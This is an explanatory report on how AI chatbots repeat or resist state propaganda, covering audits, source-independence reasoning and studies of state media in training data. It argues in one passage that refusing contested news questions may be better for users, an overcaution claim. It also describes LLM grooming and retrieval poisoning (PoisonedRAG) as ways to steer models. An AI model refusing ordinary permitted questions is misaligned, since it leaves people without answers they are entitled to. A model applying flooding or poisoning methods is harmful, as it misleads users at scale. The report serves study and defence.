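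Auditors measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda by starting with claims they already know to be false. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an August 2026 test that used 30 questions NPR wrote with Isis Blachez and Ines Chomnalez of NewsGuard. The questions were based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the chatbots probably had to search for many of the answers instead of relying on training.

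On average, the chatbots rejected the false claims about 75% of the time, which NPR considered surprisingly good. Search engines' AI summaries called for more caution, though how much depended on the product. This seems to conflict with the Latvian study, in which Google's AI Overviews cited hostile sources less often than Gemini did, but the two tests measured different things. A summary can repeat a falsehood while citing a respectable page or no page at all.

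NewsGuard has run similar tests for years. As the company explained in Lawfare, its analysts pose as different kinds of users and test chatbots on claims from a database of hundreds of falsehoods, including some spread by Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Not every claim comes from state media, but the audits show how much the results depend on the scoring rule. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* gives the rates at which chatbots repeated false claims or refused to answer in August 2024 and August 2025. The rejections in the last row are the remainder after subtracting both rates from 100%.

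| Response to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected it | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots repeated false claims almost twice as often as before, which made the headlines, but they also rejected more of them. They had gained access to live search and stopped declining questions about the news, and the answers that replaced the refusals were a mixture of good and bad. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved depends on whether a user is better off with no answer than with a wrong one. I think most users are probably better off with no answer on a contested news story, since they can look elsewhere.

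Results for individual chatbots need more caution than the averages. The Decoder reported that repetition rates in the August 2025 audit ranged from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for the model from Inflection, a smaller American company. Gemini's rate was 16.67%. These percentages are consistent with 30 prompts per chatbot, in which case the gap between Claude and Gemini would be only two answers.

Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes a July 2026 audit that distinguished between repeating propaganda and omitting context. Researchers tested five models in three languages with prompts based on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI), a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. R-FBI presents itself as a human rights group, so it isn't openly state-run.

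The researchers judged that 16.6% of the answers could serve as propaganda. Another 30.9% covered the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked false claims in some way. The models therefore failed in about a sixth of cases, or nearly half if not mentioning the sanctions also counts as a failure.

The worst answers used R-FBI material to support allegations, rather than only citing it. Euronews reports that GPT-4.1 Mini cited an R-FBI article as evidence for the allegation that processed human meat was reaching Ukrainian frontline warehouses and shops. Mistral Small 3.2 supported a claim about cryptocurrency mining by President Zelensky, citing a supposed months-long R-FBI investigation. Both are small, inexpensive models that were no longer new when the article appeared, so the results may not hold for the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

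### Asking for RT by name

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, asked six chatbots for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, such as RT and Sputnik. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full press reviews with headlines, links and quotations, and didn't consistently mention the sanctions, according to Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. Gemini, from Google, and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, resisted at first but complied when RSF repeated its requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout, citing the sanctions.

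OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at the evidence, a response The Insider also reported. RSF wants the European Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is failing in its duty to prevent systemic risks of disinformation. It also wants the Commission to open infringement proceedings over the other chatbots.

RSF's test mainly measures whether chatbots comply with sanctions. The user has already chosen the source, so the chatbot doesn't have to decide whom to believe, and someone who asks for RT's headlines may be a journalist or a propaganda researcher. RSF's result is therefore not further evidence that chatbots trust Russian media.

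Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) notes that the chatbots sometimes produced their summaries after finding web pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. In those cases, the relevant fact was in the model's input, but the user still might not have learned it. Similarly, the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment identified the more reliable observer but then made little use of that fact.

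A sanctions list is also a poor substitute for a list of state media. The EU forbids broadcasting content from the entities it has listed, as Nazari explains in a report on how Facebook enforces the ban. As of July 2024, that list didn't include TASS. R-FBI is under sanctions but isn't a state news outlet. A chatbot that blocked only sanctioned sites could still cite TASS without a label. If it blocked all state media, it would lose the best record of what the Russian government says.

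Insight News Media found that several chatbot platforms sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last quarter of 2025, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). The total doesn't separate people who asked for RT from people who asked a neutral question and clicked on a source the chatbot cited. Only visits from the second group would reflect badly on the chatbot's choice of sources.

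### State media beyond Russia

Audits of pro-China claims also find that results vary by language. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, a NewsGuard audit, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools with ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the different sources and systems the tools rely on in each language.

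The gap is much smaller than the one between Russian and Latvian, but the two aren't comparable because one is a difference in repeated falsehoods and the other is a difference in citations, most of which were attached to accurate answers. With only ten claims, one or two especially successful ones could also shift the result.

In August, the same researchers found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*). The claims came from Chinese state media or from pro-China social media accounts, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

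NewsGuard attributes the gap mainly to refusals, since the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. The 53% is therefore not the rate at which they spread propaganda. RSF saw the same behaviour in an earlier test of three Chinese chatbots, described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*. None of them gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention in 2017, and one suggested changing the subject. A refusal doesn't give the user a false belief, but it does keep them from learning that the state's version is wrong.

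Refusals may come from the product rather than the model inside it. Euronews (2026) reported on a study of six chatbots that included Alice, from the Russian company Yandex. Alice refused to answer questions in English, mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers in Ukrainian, and mainly gave pro-Kremlin answers in Russian. When the researchers asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, Alice began with a correct answer, then replaced it with a statement that it couldn't respond. A separate filter probably acted after the model had started to write.

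An agent built on a Chinese model with downloadable weights doesn't include the filters of the company's own chatbot, so NewsGuard's 53% may not apply to it. The agent may still have preferences that the model acquired in training.

The audits are also lopsided because their designers chose in advance which governments to look for. The Latvian study counted sources from "hostile" states, a category that by definition excludes NATO members. The NPR test covered China, Iran and Russia. No published audit seems to have similarly counted how often chatbots cite US government statements or government-funded American outlets such as Voice of America, or checked whether chatbots label these sources.

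Without that comparison, we can't easily tell whether chatbots are especially prone to citing Russian state sources without comment or treat official sources from every country this way. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour government bodies, which makes the second explanation plausible. An auditor could test it by asking chatbots about disputed military actions by several countries, including the United States, and applying the same rule for state control to every source they cite. Wilde and colleagues' labelling rules would be a reasonable starting point.

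## Can models tell when many reports come from one hand?

Models sometimes trace several reports back to one speaker, but not reliably. Researchers have hardly tested whether an agent detects, during a search, that the pages it opened are copies of each other. Most of the evidence comes from audits of which claims chatbots repeat. These audits show what happens when a model misses a common origin, but seldom whether it checked for one.

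TASS and RT publish under their own names, but in coordinated inauthentic reporting, one actor publishes through many outlets or accounts that pose as independent. An agent can therefore mistake a single source for several that agree.

### Why ten copies count as one report

In the simplified Kostiantynivka example, the state agency's report had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the wire service's denial had a ratio of 1/8. Together they left a 16% chance that Russia had captured the city. Now suppose that the agency's claim appears on ten sites, namely the agency's own and nine others that copied it. An agent that takes all ten for independent reports multiplies by 1.5 ten times:

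odds = 1.5¹⁰ × 1/8 ≈ 7.2

probability of capture = 7.2 / 8.2 ≈ 88%

The copies should have changed nothing. A site that reprints everything the agency publishes will carry the claim whether or not it is true, so once the agency has published, each copy has a ratio of 1:

odds = 1.5 × 1⁹ × 1/8 = 0.1875

probability of capture ≈ 16%

The mistake takes the agent from doubting the claim to mostly believing it, without any new facts. Six sites are enough to raise its estimate above 50%, and a propagandist can add sites cheaply.

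Some sites are only partly independent of the agency they copy. A local paper might usually reprint the agency's story but occasionally drop it after phoning someone in the city. If the paper runs the story with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.8 when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 1.125. Nine such papers, each checking independently, would raise the probability of capture from 16% to about 35%.

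Copies of a good report need the same treatment. If two newspapers print the wire service's denial and the agent counts it twice, its estimate of the chance of capture falls to about 2%, which is lower than one denial justifies.

Schuster and colleagues' repetition experiments showed that models are prone to this error. Newer models discount copies better, but mainly when the prompt states that the reports share an origin, which an agent on the open web has to discover for itself.

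### Signs of a common origin

| Sign | What an agent could check | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Whether the pages have sentences or mistakes in common | Honest papers print the same wire copy, and paraphrasing hides real copying |
| Timing | Whether the pages appeared within minutes of each other | Every outlet hurries after a real event |
| Ownership | Imprints, domain registrations, identical site templates | Owners can hide, and one company can own several separate newsrooms |
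| Links | Whether the pages link to each other or to the same page | Many news sites don't link to their sources |
| Original speaker | Whose statement each page relies on | A page can leave the speaker out or invent one |

Researchers who look for coordinated accounts on social media use most of these signs. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) lists similarity, timing, duplicated content and network links, and warns that not every coordinated pattern comes from manipulation. That warning matters much less for deciding what to believe than for accusing a network of deceit, because ten newspapers running the same Reuters story should count as one report even if all ten are honest.

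Wording and timing are becoming less useful for telling whether many reports come from one source. *TeleTwin* (2026), a testbed for detecting influence operations on Telegram, points out that a language model can turn one message into any number of paraphrases and translations at no cost. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts also vary their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities.

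A shared original speaker is probably the best sign an agent has that several news reports come from one source. A story about a captured village usually still rests on somebody's statement that the village fell, even after many rewordings and translations. The agent can look for that statement in text it has already opened, without any special tools.

### The village of Volnoye

In a study published in October 2026, GDI showed one model tracing a claim in this way and another failing to. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are topics that reliable outlets have covered little or not at all, so a search finds mainly sources with a stake in the topic. The questions covered topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims.

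| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of the answers that repeated it: presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of the answers that repeated it: flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of the answers that repeated it: did neither (the remainder) | 12% | 32% |

The models repeated claims equally often, but Mistral presented them as true more often than Claude did. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all answers that presented a claim as true, about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

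One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral answered yes and named the Russian defence ministry as its source, with no caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that all the reports it had found came from Sputnik and TASS, which cited the ministry directly. It also said it could find no confirmation from Ukrainian officials, ISW or DeepState.

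Claude's answer counts the several pages as a single source with a stake in the claim, as the calculation above requires. Mistral's answer also named that source, the ministry, but cited it as support for the claim when it should have treated it as a reason for doubt.

The percentages in the table are a better basis for ranking the two models than a single pair of answers, though. When GDI put the same question to Mistral eight times, the answers fell into four categories, from stating the capture as fact to saying there was no evidence for it. In the best answer, Mistral pointed out that ISW's assessments did not list Volnoye among the places Russia had recently taken. The model was evidently able to make this check but did not make it every time.

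ISW's silence is also informative, because ISW maps the front daily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ISW would mention no capture with probability 0.1 if one had happened and 0.95 if it had not. The silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11. Combined with the ministry's claim, which has a ratio of 1.5, it leaves a 14% chance of capture, close to the result with an outright denial. The silence would be much weaker evidence for a hamlet too small for ISW to cover.

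As with Kostiantynivka, the spelling in the question may have biased the search, because "Volnoye" is the Russian form of the Ukrainian name Vilne. A careful agent would search for both spellings.

Counting links would have been a misleading way to compare these two models. GDI never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik, the state's best-known outlets, but it did see Claude do so. Claude also read more high-risk sites in total, but drew its answers from fewer state-linked ones. Mistral still repeated the ministry's claim, presumably from sites that relay it. One of Claude's two search methods produced no citations, so GDI had to read Claude's answers to work out their sources.

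### Why other audits give better results

Chatbots rejected about three quarters of false claims in the test by NPR and NewsGuard, but GDI found that models repeated claims in seven out of ten answers. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if a warning follows. When only answers that present the claim as true are counted, the rates are 20% and 34%, not far from the roughly one quarter of claims that chatbots failed to reject in the NPR and NewsGuard test.

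The choice of claims probably accounts for much of the rest. Auditors usually start from narratives that somebody has already investigated, so a search can turn up a rebuttal. GDI deliberately picked claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. Its figures show how models behave in a data void but give little indication of how often an ordinary user encounters one.

A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language shows how much this choice matters. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* (2026) reports that the institute asked sixty models 75 questions, in three languages, about 14 propaganda narratives. Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. But the models had no web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), so the benchmark measured what they had learned about narratives already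 in circulation. A model can score very well on this and still relay a ministry's claim about an unfamiliar village. The ranking agrees with GDI's, but a Claude model graded the answers and may have favoured its own family. Experts at Propastop validated the grader, which reduces that concern but doesn't remove it.

Breaking news can open a data void even on a prominent topic. On 20 October 2026, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation the next morning.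 The pages AI Overview cited did not mention the matter.

More than 850,000 people saw the video on its first day. An agent that treated reach as confirmation would have found plenty of confirmation, although all of it led back to one video from one account. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots or merely benefited from them.

Publishing a correction where there was none doesn't always fix models' answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about claims both before and after it published articles on them. For a correction to work, the agent also has to find it and give it enough weight.

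### "One source made to look like many"

*GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), the July audit by the British think tank Demos, took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI). Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded R-FBI in 2021. The audit collected about 3,000 answers, roughly four for each combination of claim, model and language.

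*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) is mainly about how models treat a sanctioned source, but it also reports that the models cited R-FBI's content through 437 different links, spread over a group of sites that reinforce each other. Miller and colleagues call this "synthetic laundering", or "one source made to look like many".

The number of links shows that R-FBI's material reached the models by many routes, but not that the models counted each route as an independent source. To establish that, an experimenter would have to change only the number of copies a model sees and check whether its answer changes.

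Miller and colleagues also argue that the operation built its pages for AI systems to find. The "GEO" in their title stands for generative engine optimisation, which means making content more likely to appear in AI answers. They report that 98% of the pages they examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and that the articles contained dense statistics, few hedges and fabricated chains of attribution. The fabricated chains are the most worrying for source tracing, because an agent gains nothing by following a claim back to its original source if the operation has invented several such sources.

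The 98% is much weaker evidence than it sounds. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing blog post about the study, points out that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting by default, and that it also appears on Demos' own page announcing the report and on the Euronews article about it. The setting therefore can't distinguish a Russian operation from a think tank. The post also objects that the prompts were leading and that the test did not separate what the models retrieved from what they remembered from training. Given the links, many answers probably did involve retrieval, but the test can't show whether any particular answer did.

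The companies also objected to the study. OpenAI told Euronews that it used a retired model, available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral said the study tested its raw model rather than its finished agent, which has built-in reasoning. Both objections are fair but limited, because many companies build their own agents on these raw models.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of copied reporting is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that publish in dozens of languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), citing NewsGuard's research, reports that the sites produce nothing original and collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine, so a reader could mistake one for a local news site.

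#### The case for deliberate flooding

In March 2025, NewsGuard said in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that the network was deliberately feeding propaganda to chatbots. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave inconclusive replies in 18.2%. Researchers call the supposed tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing falsehoods in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve them.

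The network published millions of articles, but one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors, according to The Decoder. If so few people read the articles, the operators may have written them for machines.

NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI. His remark shows that the idea was in circulation, but it is only indirect evidence about the people who run Pravda, because Dougan is known for a different operation, a set of fake local newspapers.

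*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), calls the Pravda network "almost certainly intended" to shape models' responses. The lab found that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many AI developers use, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It attributes the growth partly to site maps that make the pages easy for crawlers to collect. Ordinary publishers who want search traffic also provide site maps, so they are only weak evidence of intent. The pages' presence in the archive also doesn't guarantee that any model trained on them.

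#### The case for data voids

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed NewsGuard's account. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, and that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. In their own audit, from April 2025, 21 of 416 answers supported disinformation and 34 referred to Pravda sites.

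They reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of prompts, while data voids would confine them to obscure ones. Each prompt received 32 answers, which allows a comparison:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 prompts) | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| Specific claims from NewsGuard's report (5 prompts) | 160 | 14 (9%) |
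| Niche claims found in Pravda stories (5 prompts) | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The pattern in the table is good evidence that Pravda pages surface where better coverage is missing, but much weaker evidence about what the operators intended. Someone who floods the web on purpose will also succeed mainly where there is little competition, so we would expect the same pattern with or without that intent.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the network isn't trying to exploit data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on niche topics. But an operator who can translate everything for almost nothing doesn't need to find the voids first, because publishing everywhere will fill some of them by accident.

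Neither theory fully explains their figures. Only four of the 21 answers that supported disinformation cited a Pravda link in support. Two thirds of the 21 came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Most of the false answers must therefore have come from something else, such as other websites, the models' training or invention.

The answers containing the other 30 Pravda links are the most direct evidence of whether chatbots recognise the network. Only one explicitly flagged a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which treats a network that copies its material as a news organisation with a differing account.

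#### How far the two sides disagree

The explanations are compatible, and NewsGuard has offered both. In 2024 its co-chief executive, Crovitz, had already blamed missing coverage in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and NewsGuard's contribution to Lawfare describes data voids and deliberate grooming as separate causes of the same failure. The remaining disagreement is about how often the failure happens and whether the network is responsible for it.

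The sceptics have the stronger case on frequency. NewsGuard's 33.5% figure came from stories it had selected because the network spread them. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in raising alarm, because it released the audit alongside a new service to protect AI companies from such material. In the larger Latvian election study of 2026, only 1% of citations of hostile sources went to the Pravda network, which also supports the sceptics. The evidence on intent leans towards NewsGuard and DFRLab, but nobody has produced a document or a witness from inside the network.

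Counting links to Pravda sites may understate the network's reach. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), produced with the Finnish company CheckFirst, traced links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. According to Ridl, a site that analyzes Russian politics, the French agency Viginum, which tracks foreign digital interference, also documented the systematic insertion of such links into Wikipedia. An agent that finds a claim on both a Pravda site and Wikipedia may count these as two sources, one of them respectable, when Wikipedia is only citing the network.

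### A whole network or three pages

Researchers have good methods for exposing coordination when they can see everything the accounts do. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes the usual one. Researchers connect each account to its actions, such as posting a particular link or hashtag. Then they connect any two accounts that took the same action, and strengthen the connection for each further action the two share. Groups with unusually strong connections may be coordinating.

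The method depends on repetition. Two unrelated newspapers that each publish 200 stories a month might cover the same event within the same hour 15 times. Two sites under one operator might do so 180 times. Any one of those 180 matches would look innocent by itself, since two outlets often cover the same event at once. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) makes the broader point that studying accounts in isolation can hide coordination that shows up when researchers compare them.

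*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems, such as FraudSquad, that already use language models to look for machine-written spam reviews and coordinated attacks. They combine the model's analysis of the text with a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts. Such a system can identify accounts that post at similar times and write in similar ways.

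According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), standard benchmarks inflate accuracy figures for bot detectors by splitting their data at random, which can put very similar accounts in both the training and test sets. The paper recommends training detectors on past elections and testing them on current discussion, or training on one platform and testing on another. Detectors often fail these tests because the fake personas have changed.

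We would learn little about a search agent even from a perfect detector of this kind. The detector receives thousands of accounts with their full histories and is told to look for coordination, whereas the agent receives a question about a village and one story from each of three sites. The agent has no record of what else the sites published and has not been told that they might be related.

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a searching agent notices when some of the handful of news pages it is given come from the same operator. A few audits come close. In 2024 NewsGuard tested chatbots on stories from 167 sites in Dougan's operation that posed as local American newspapers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* reports that about a third of the answers repeated the stories. Fake local papers could therefore fool the chatbots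 of the time, but the result doesn't show whether the chatbots would have recognised the sites as related if asked, and those models are now long out of date.

The Decoder reported that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Whatever Microsoft had changed applied to the web addresses, and Copilot did not recognise the same publisher at a new one. Lists of blocked sites are only a partial solution for the same reason.

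Security researchers have studied a related problem by planting false documents in the collections that models search. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, found that a handful of planted texts that agreed with each other changed most of a model's answers to the targeted questions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) repeated such tests on datasets expanded with more correct documents, so the original and expanded datasets differ roughly as a data void differs from a well-covered topic. However, the tests used ordinary factual questions, and the planted texts did not pose as rival newspapers.

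A direct test would be fairly easy to build. An experimenter could write pages about an invented event and separately vary the number of pages and the number of independent reporters behind them. Some copies would be word for word, some would be paraphrased or translated, and some would carry the name of a made-up local paper. The agent would report how likely the claim is to be true and how many separate sources support it. Its confidence should rise with the number of independent reporters but not with the number of copies.

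The test would also need independent reports that agree, such as those of three reporters who each saw the same flooded street and described it in similar words. An agent that always suspects coordination would pass a test made only of copies, but it would also discount independent reports that agree, which are the best evidence news coverage can offer.

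## How does training shape which sources a model trusts?

Training can lead a model to repeat a source's views, trust the source, or both. A model trained on thousands of reworded TASS reports might describe the war in Ukraine much as TASS does but still call TASS unreliable when a user asks. Researchers have good evidence that models absorb the views of state media, but they know much less about how a model comes to trust one outlet more than another.

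A view absorbed in training is probably harder for a news-reading agent to handle than a view in an article it reads. The agent can discount an article labeled as coming from TASS, the Russian state news agency, but a view from training has no source label.

### State-written text in a public training set

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how government control of the media affects language models. Five concern China and one covers 37 other countries. The researchers accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together.

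They first looked for Chinese state text in CulturaX, a public training set made from the Common Crawl web archive. Its Chinese part contains about 189 million documents. For comparison, they assembled two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

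The researchers compared documents by the five-word sequences they share. If each sequence appears only once in a document, the measure is:

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in the web page × sequences in the state article)

A web page with 900 sequences and a state article with 400 would need to share 120 to reach the researchers' threshold for a match, 120/600 = 0.2. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% showed copying, either from each other or from a third text, and the other judged that 95% did.

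About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. When the researchers ran the same comparison with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, only 0.13% of the documents matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate of 1.64%.

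Only 12.2% of the documents that matched the state articles came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. The 12.2% is probably too low because the researchers' list of government and news sites was incomplete. But most of the matching documents shared only some passages with the state articles, and Waight and colleagues think the spread of official phrases across the Chinese internet explains more of the matches than direct copying does.

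A model that learns an official phrase from a machine manufacturer's website has little basis for connecting it with the government. It can learn the phrase, and perhaps the view behind it, without learning anything about *People's Daily* or Xinhua. Because most of this text appears on sites other than known state outlets, a developer who removed all of those outlets from the training data would leave most of it in place.

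Text from state media is also easier to collect than much independent journalism. FDD, an American national security think tank, points out that many prominent Western outlets charge for access and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media stay open (FDD 2026). FDD is mainly concerned with what chatbots cite, but Waight and colleagues make a similar argument about training data.

### What commercial models have memorised

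OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested their models for traces of it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and about as many that were typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending, using a normalised edit distance:

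distance = character changes needed to turn one text into the other / length of the longer text

A phrase counted as memorised if the distance was below 0.4. For example, if the real ending and the continuation are both 30 characters long, ten changes give a distance of 0.33, so the phrase counts as memorised.

The five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as large a share as of the ordinary phrases. Lucky guesses probably don't explain this, because the state phrases were less predictable.

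Many of the state phrases were slogans, such as a pledge to be guided by Xi Jinping's "Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era". A model could have learned such a slogan from a foreign newspaper that quoted it. Waight and colleagues therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted scripts. The models could reproduce some of these too, which is better evidence that they had trained on the articles themselves.

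Memorising a sentence doesn't require agreeing with it. The models also completed a common website disclaimer that reprinting an article doesn't mean endorsing its views.

The researchers have since repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their companion website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commenting, and allowed them answers up to four times as long. The new scoring also accepts a match anywhere in an answer, so a longer answer has more chances to match.

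### Teaching a model with scripted news

To test whether this kind of text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They made three versions by continuing its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They trained one on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages that hadn't matched the state articles. They then gave all three the same training in following English instructions.

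After every 6,400 documents, the researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether that version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. A result of 50% would mean the extra training had made no difference.

At the first check, after training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two versions also shifted towards favourable answers, but less. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and the scripts add to it. The comparison with unscripted state news is the clearest evidence that the scripts have an effect, because the topics and dates were similar.

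The answers after 64,000 documents show how large the shift could be. The researchers asked each version, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy.

| Extra training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

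These are single answers. The 80% measures how often the retrained model was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer description of the National People's Congress counts the same as calling China a democracy.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models. The scripts came near the end of Llama 2's training, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more, as the researchers warn in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. A commercial model's training data would mix the same articles with trillions of words of other text. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers couldn't run the experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because those companies reveal so little about their training.

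The new slant was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese. Waight and colleagues therefore predicted that commercial models would be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English if they had learned from Chinese state media.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The researchers first tested the prediction on GPT-3.5, with human judges. They asked it 70 questions about China in both languages and translated the answers so the judges couldn't tell which language each answer came from. On average, 75.3% of the nine judges chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

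Next, they used language models as judges to cover more models and questions.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Small differences between the two companies' models mean little because GPT-4o judged OpenAI's and Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's. Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap. Correcting the results with a sample of human judgments changed them very little.

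The gap also appeared with real users' questions. The researchers used 822 prompts from logged ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. Half of a sample of political requests from the ChatGPT logs were for finished text, such as school essays or work documents. Someone who hands in such an essay passes the slant on to readers who may not know a model wrote it.

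This gap has a different cause from the language gap in the Latvian election study, which came largely from the pages that chatbots found when they searched. An agent may face both problems at once, since a question in Chinese could bring up more state media and also lead the model to interpret it more favorably. This is plausible, but the audits measured only the tone of answers, not how a model treats two conflicting reports.

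### Thirty-seven other countries

If state media shape models through training data, the same pattern should appear wherever a government controls the press. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. That threshold makes it easier to connect a language with one government, but it excludes Russia, so the audit provides no direct evidence about that country.

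They asked the four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with each country's score on RSF's World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages differed little, or the local-language ones were somewhat more critical of the government.

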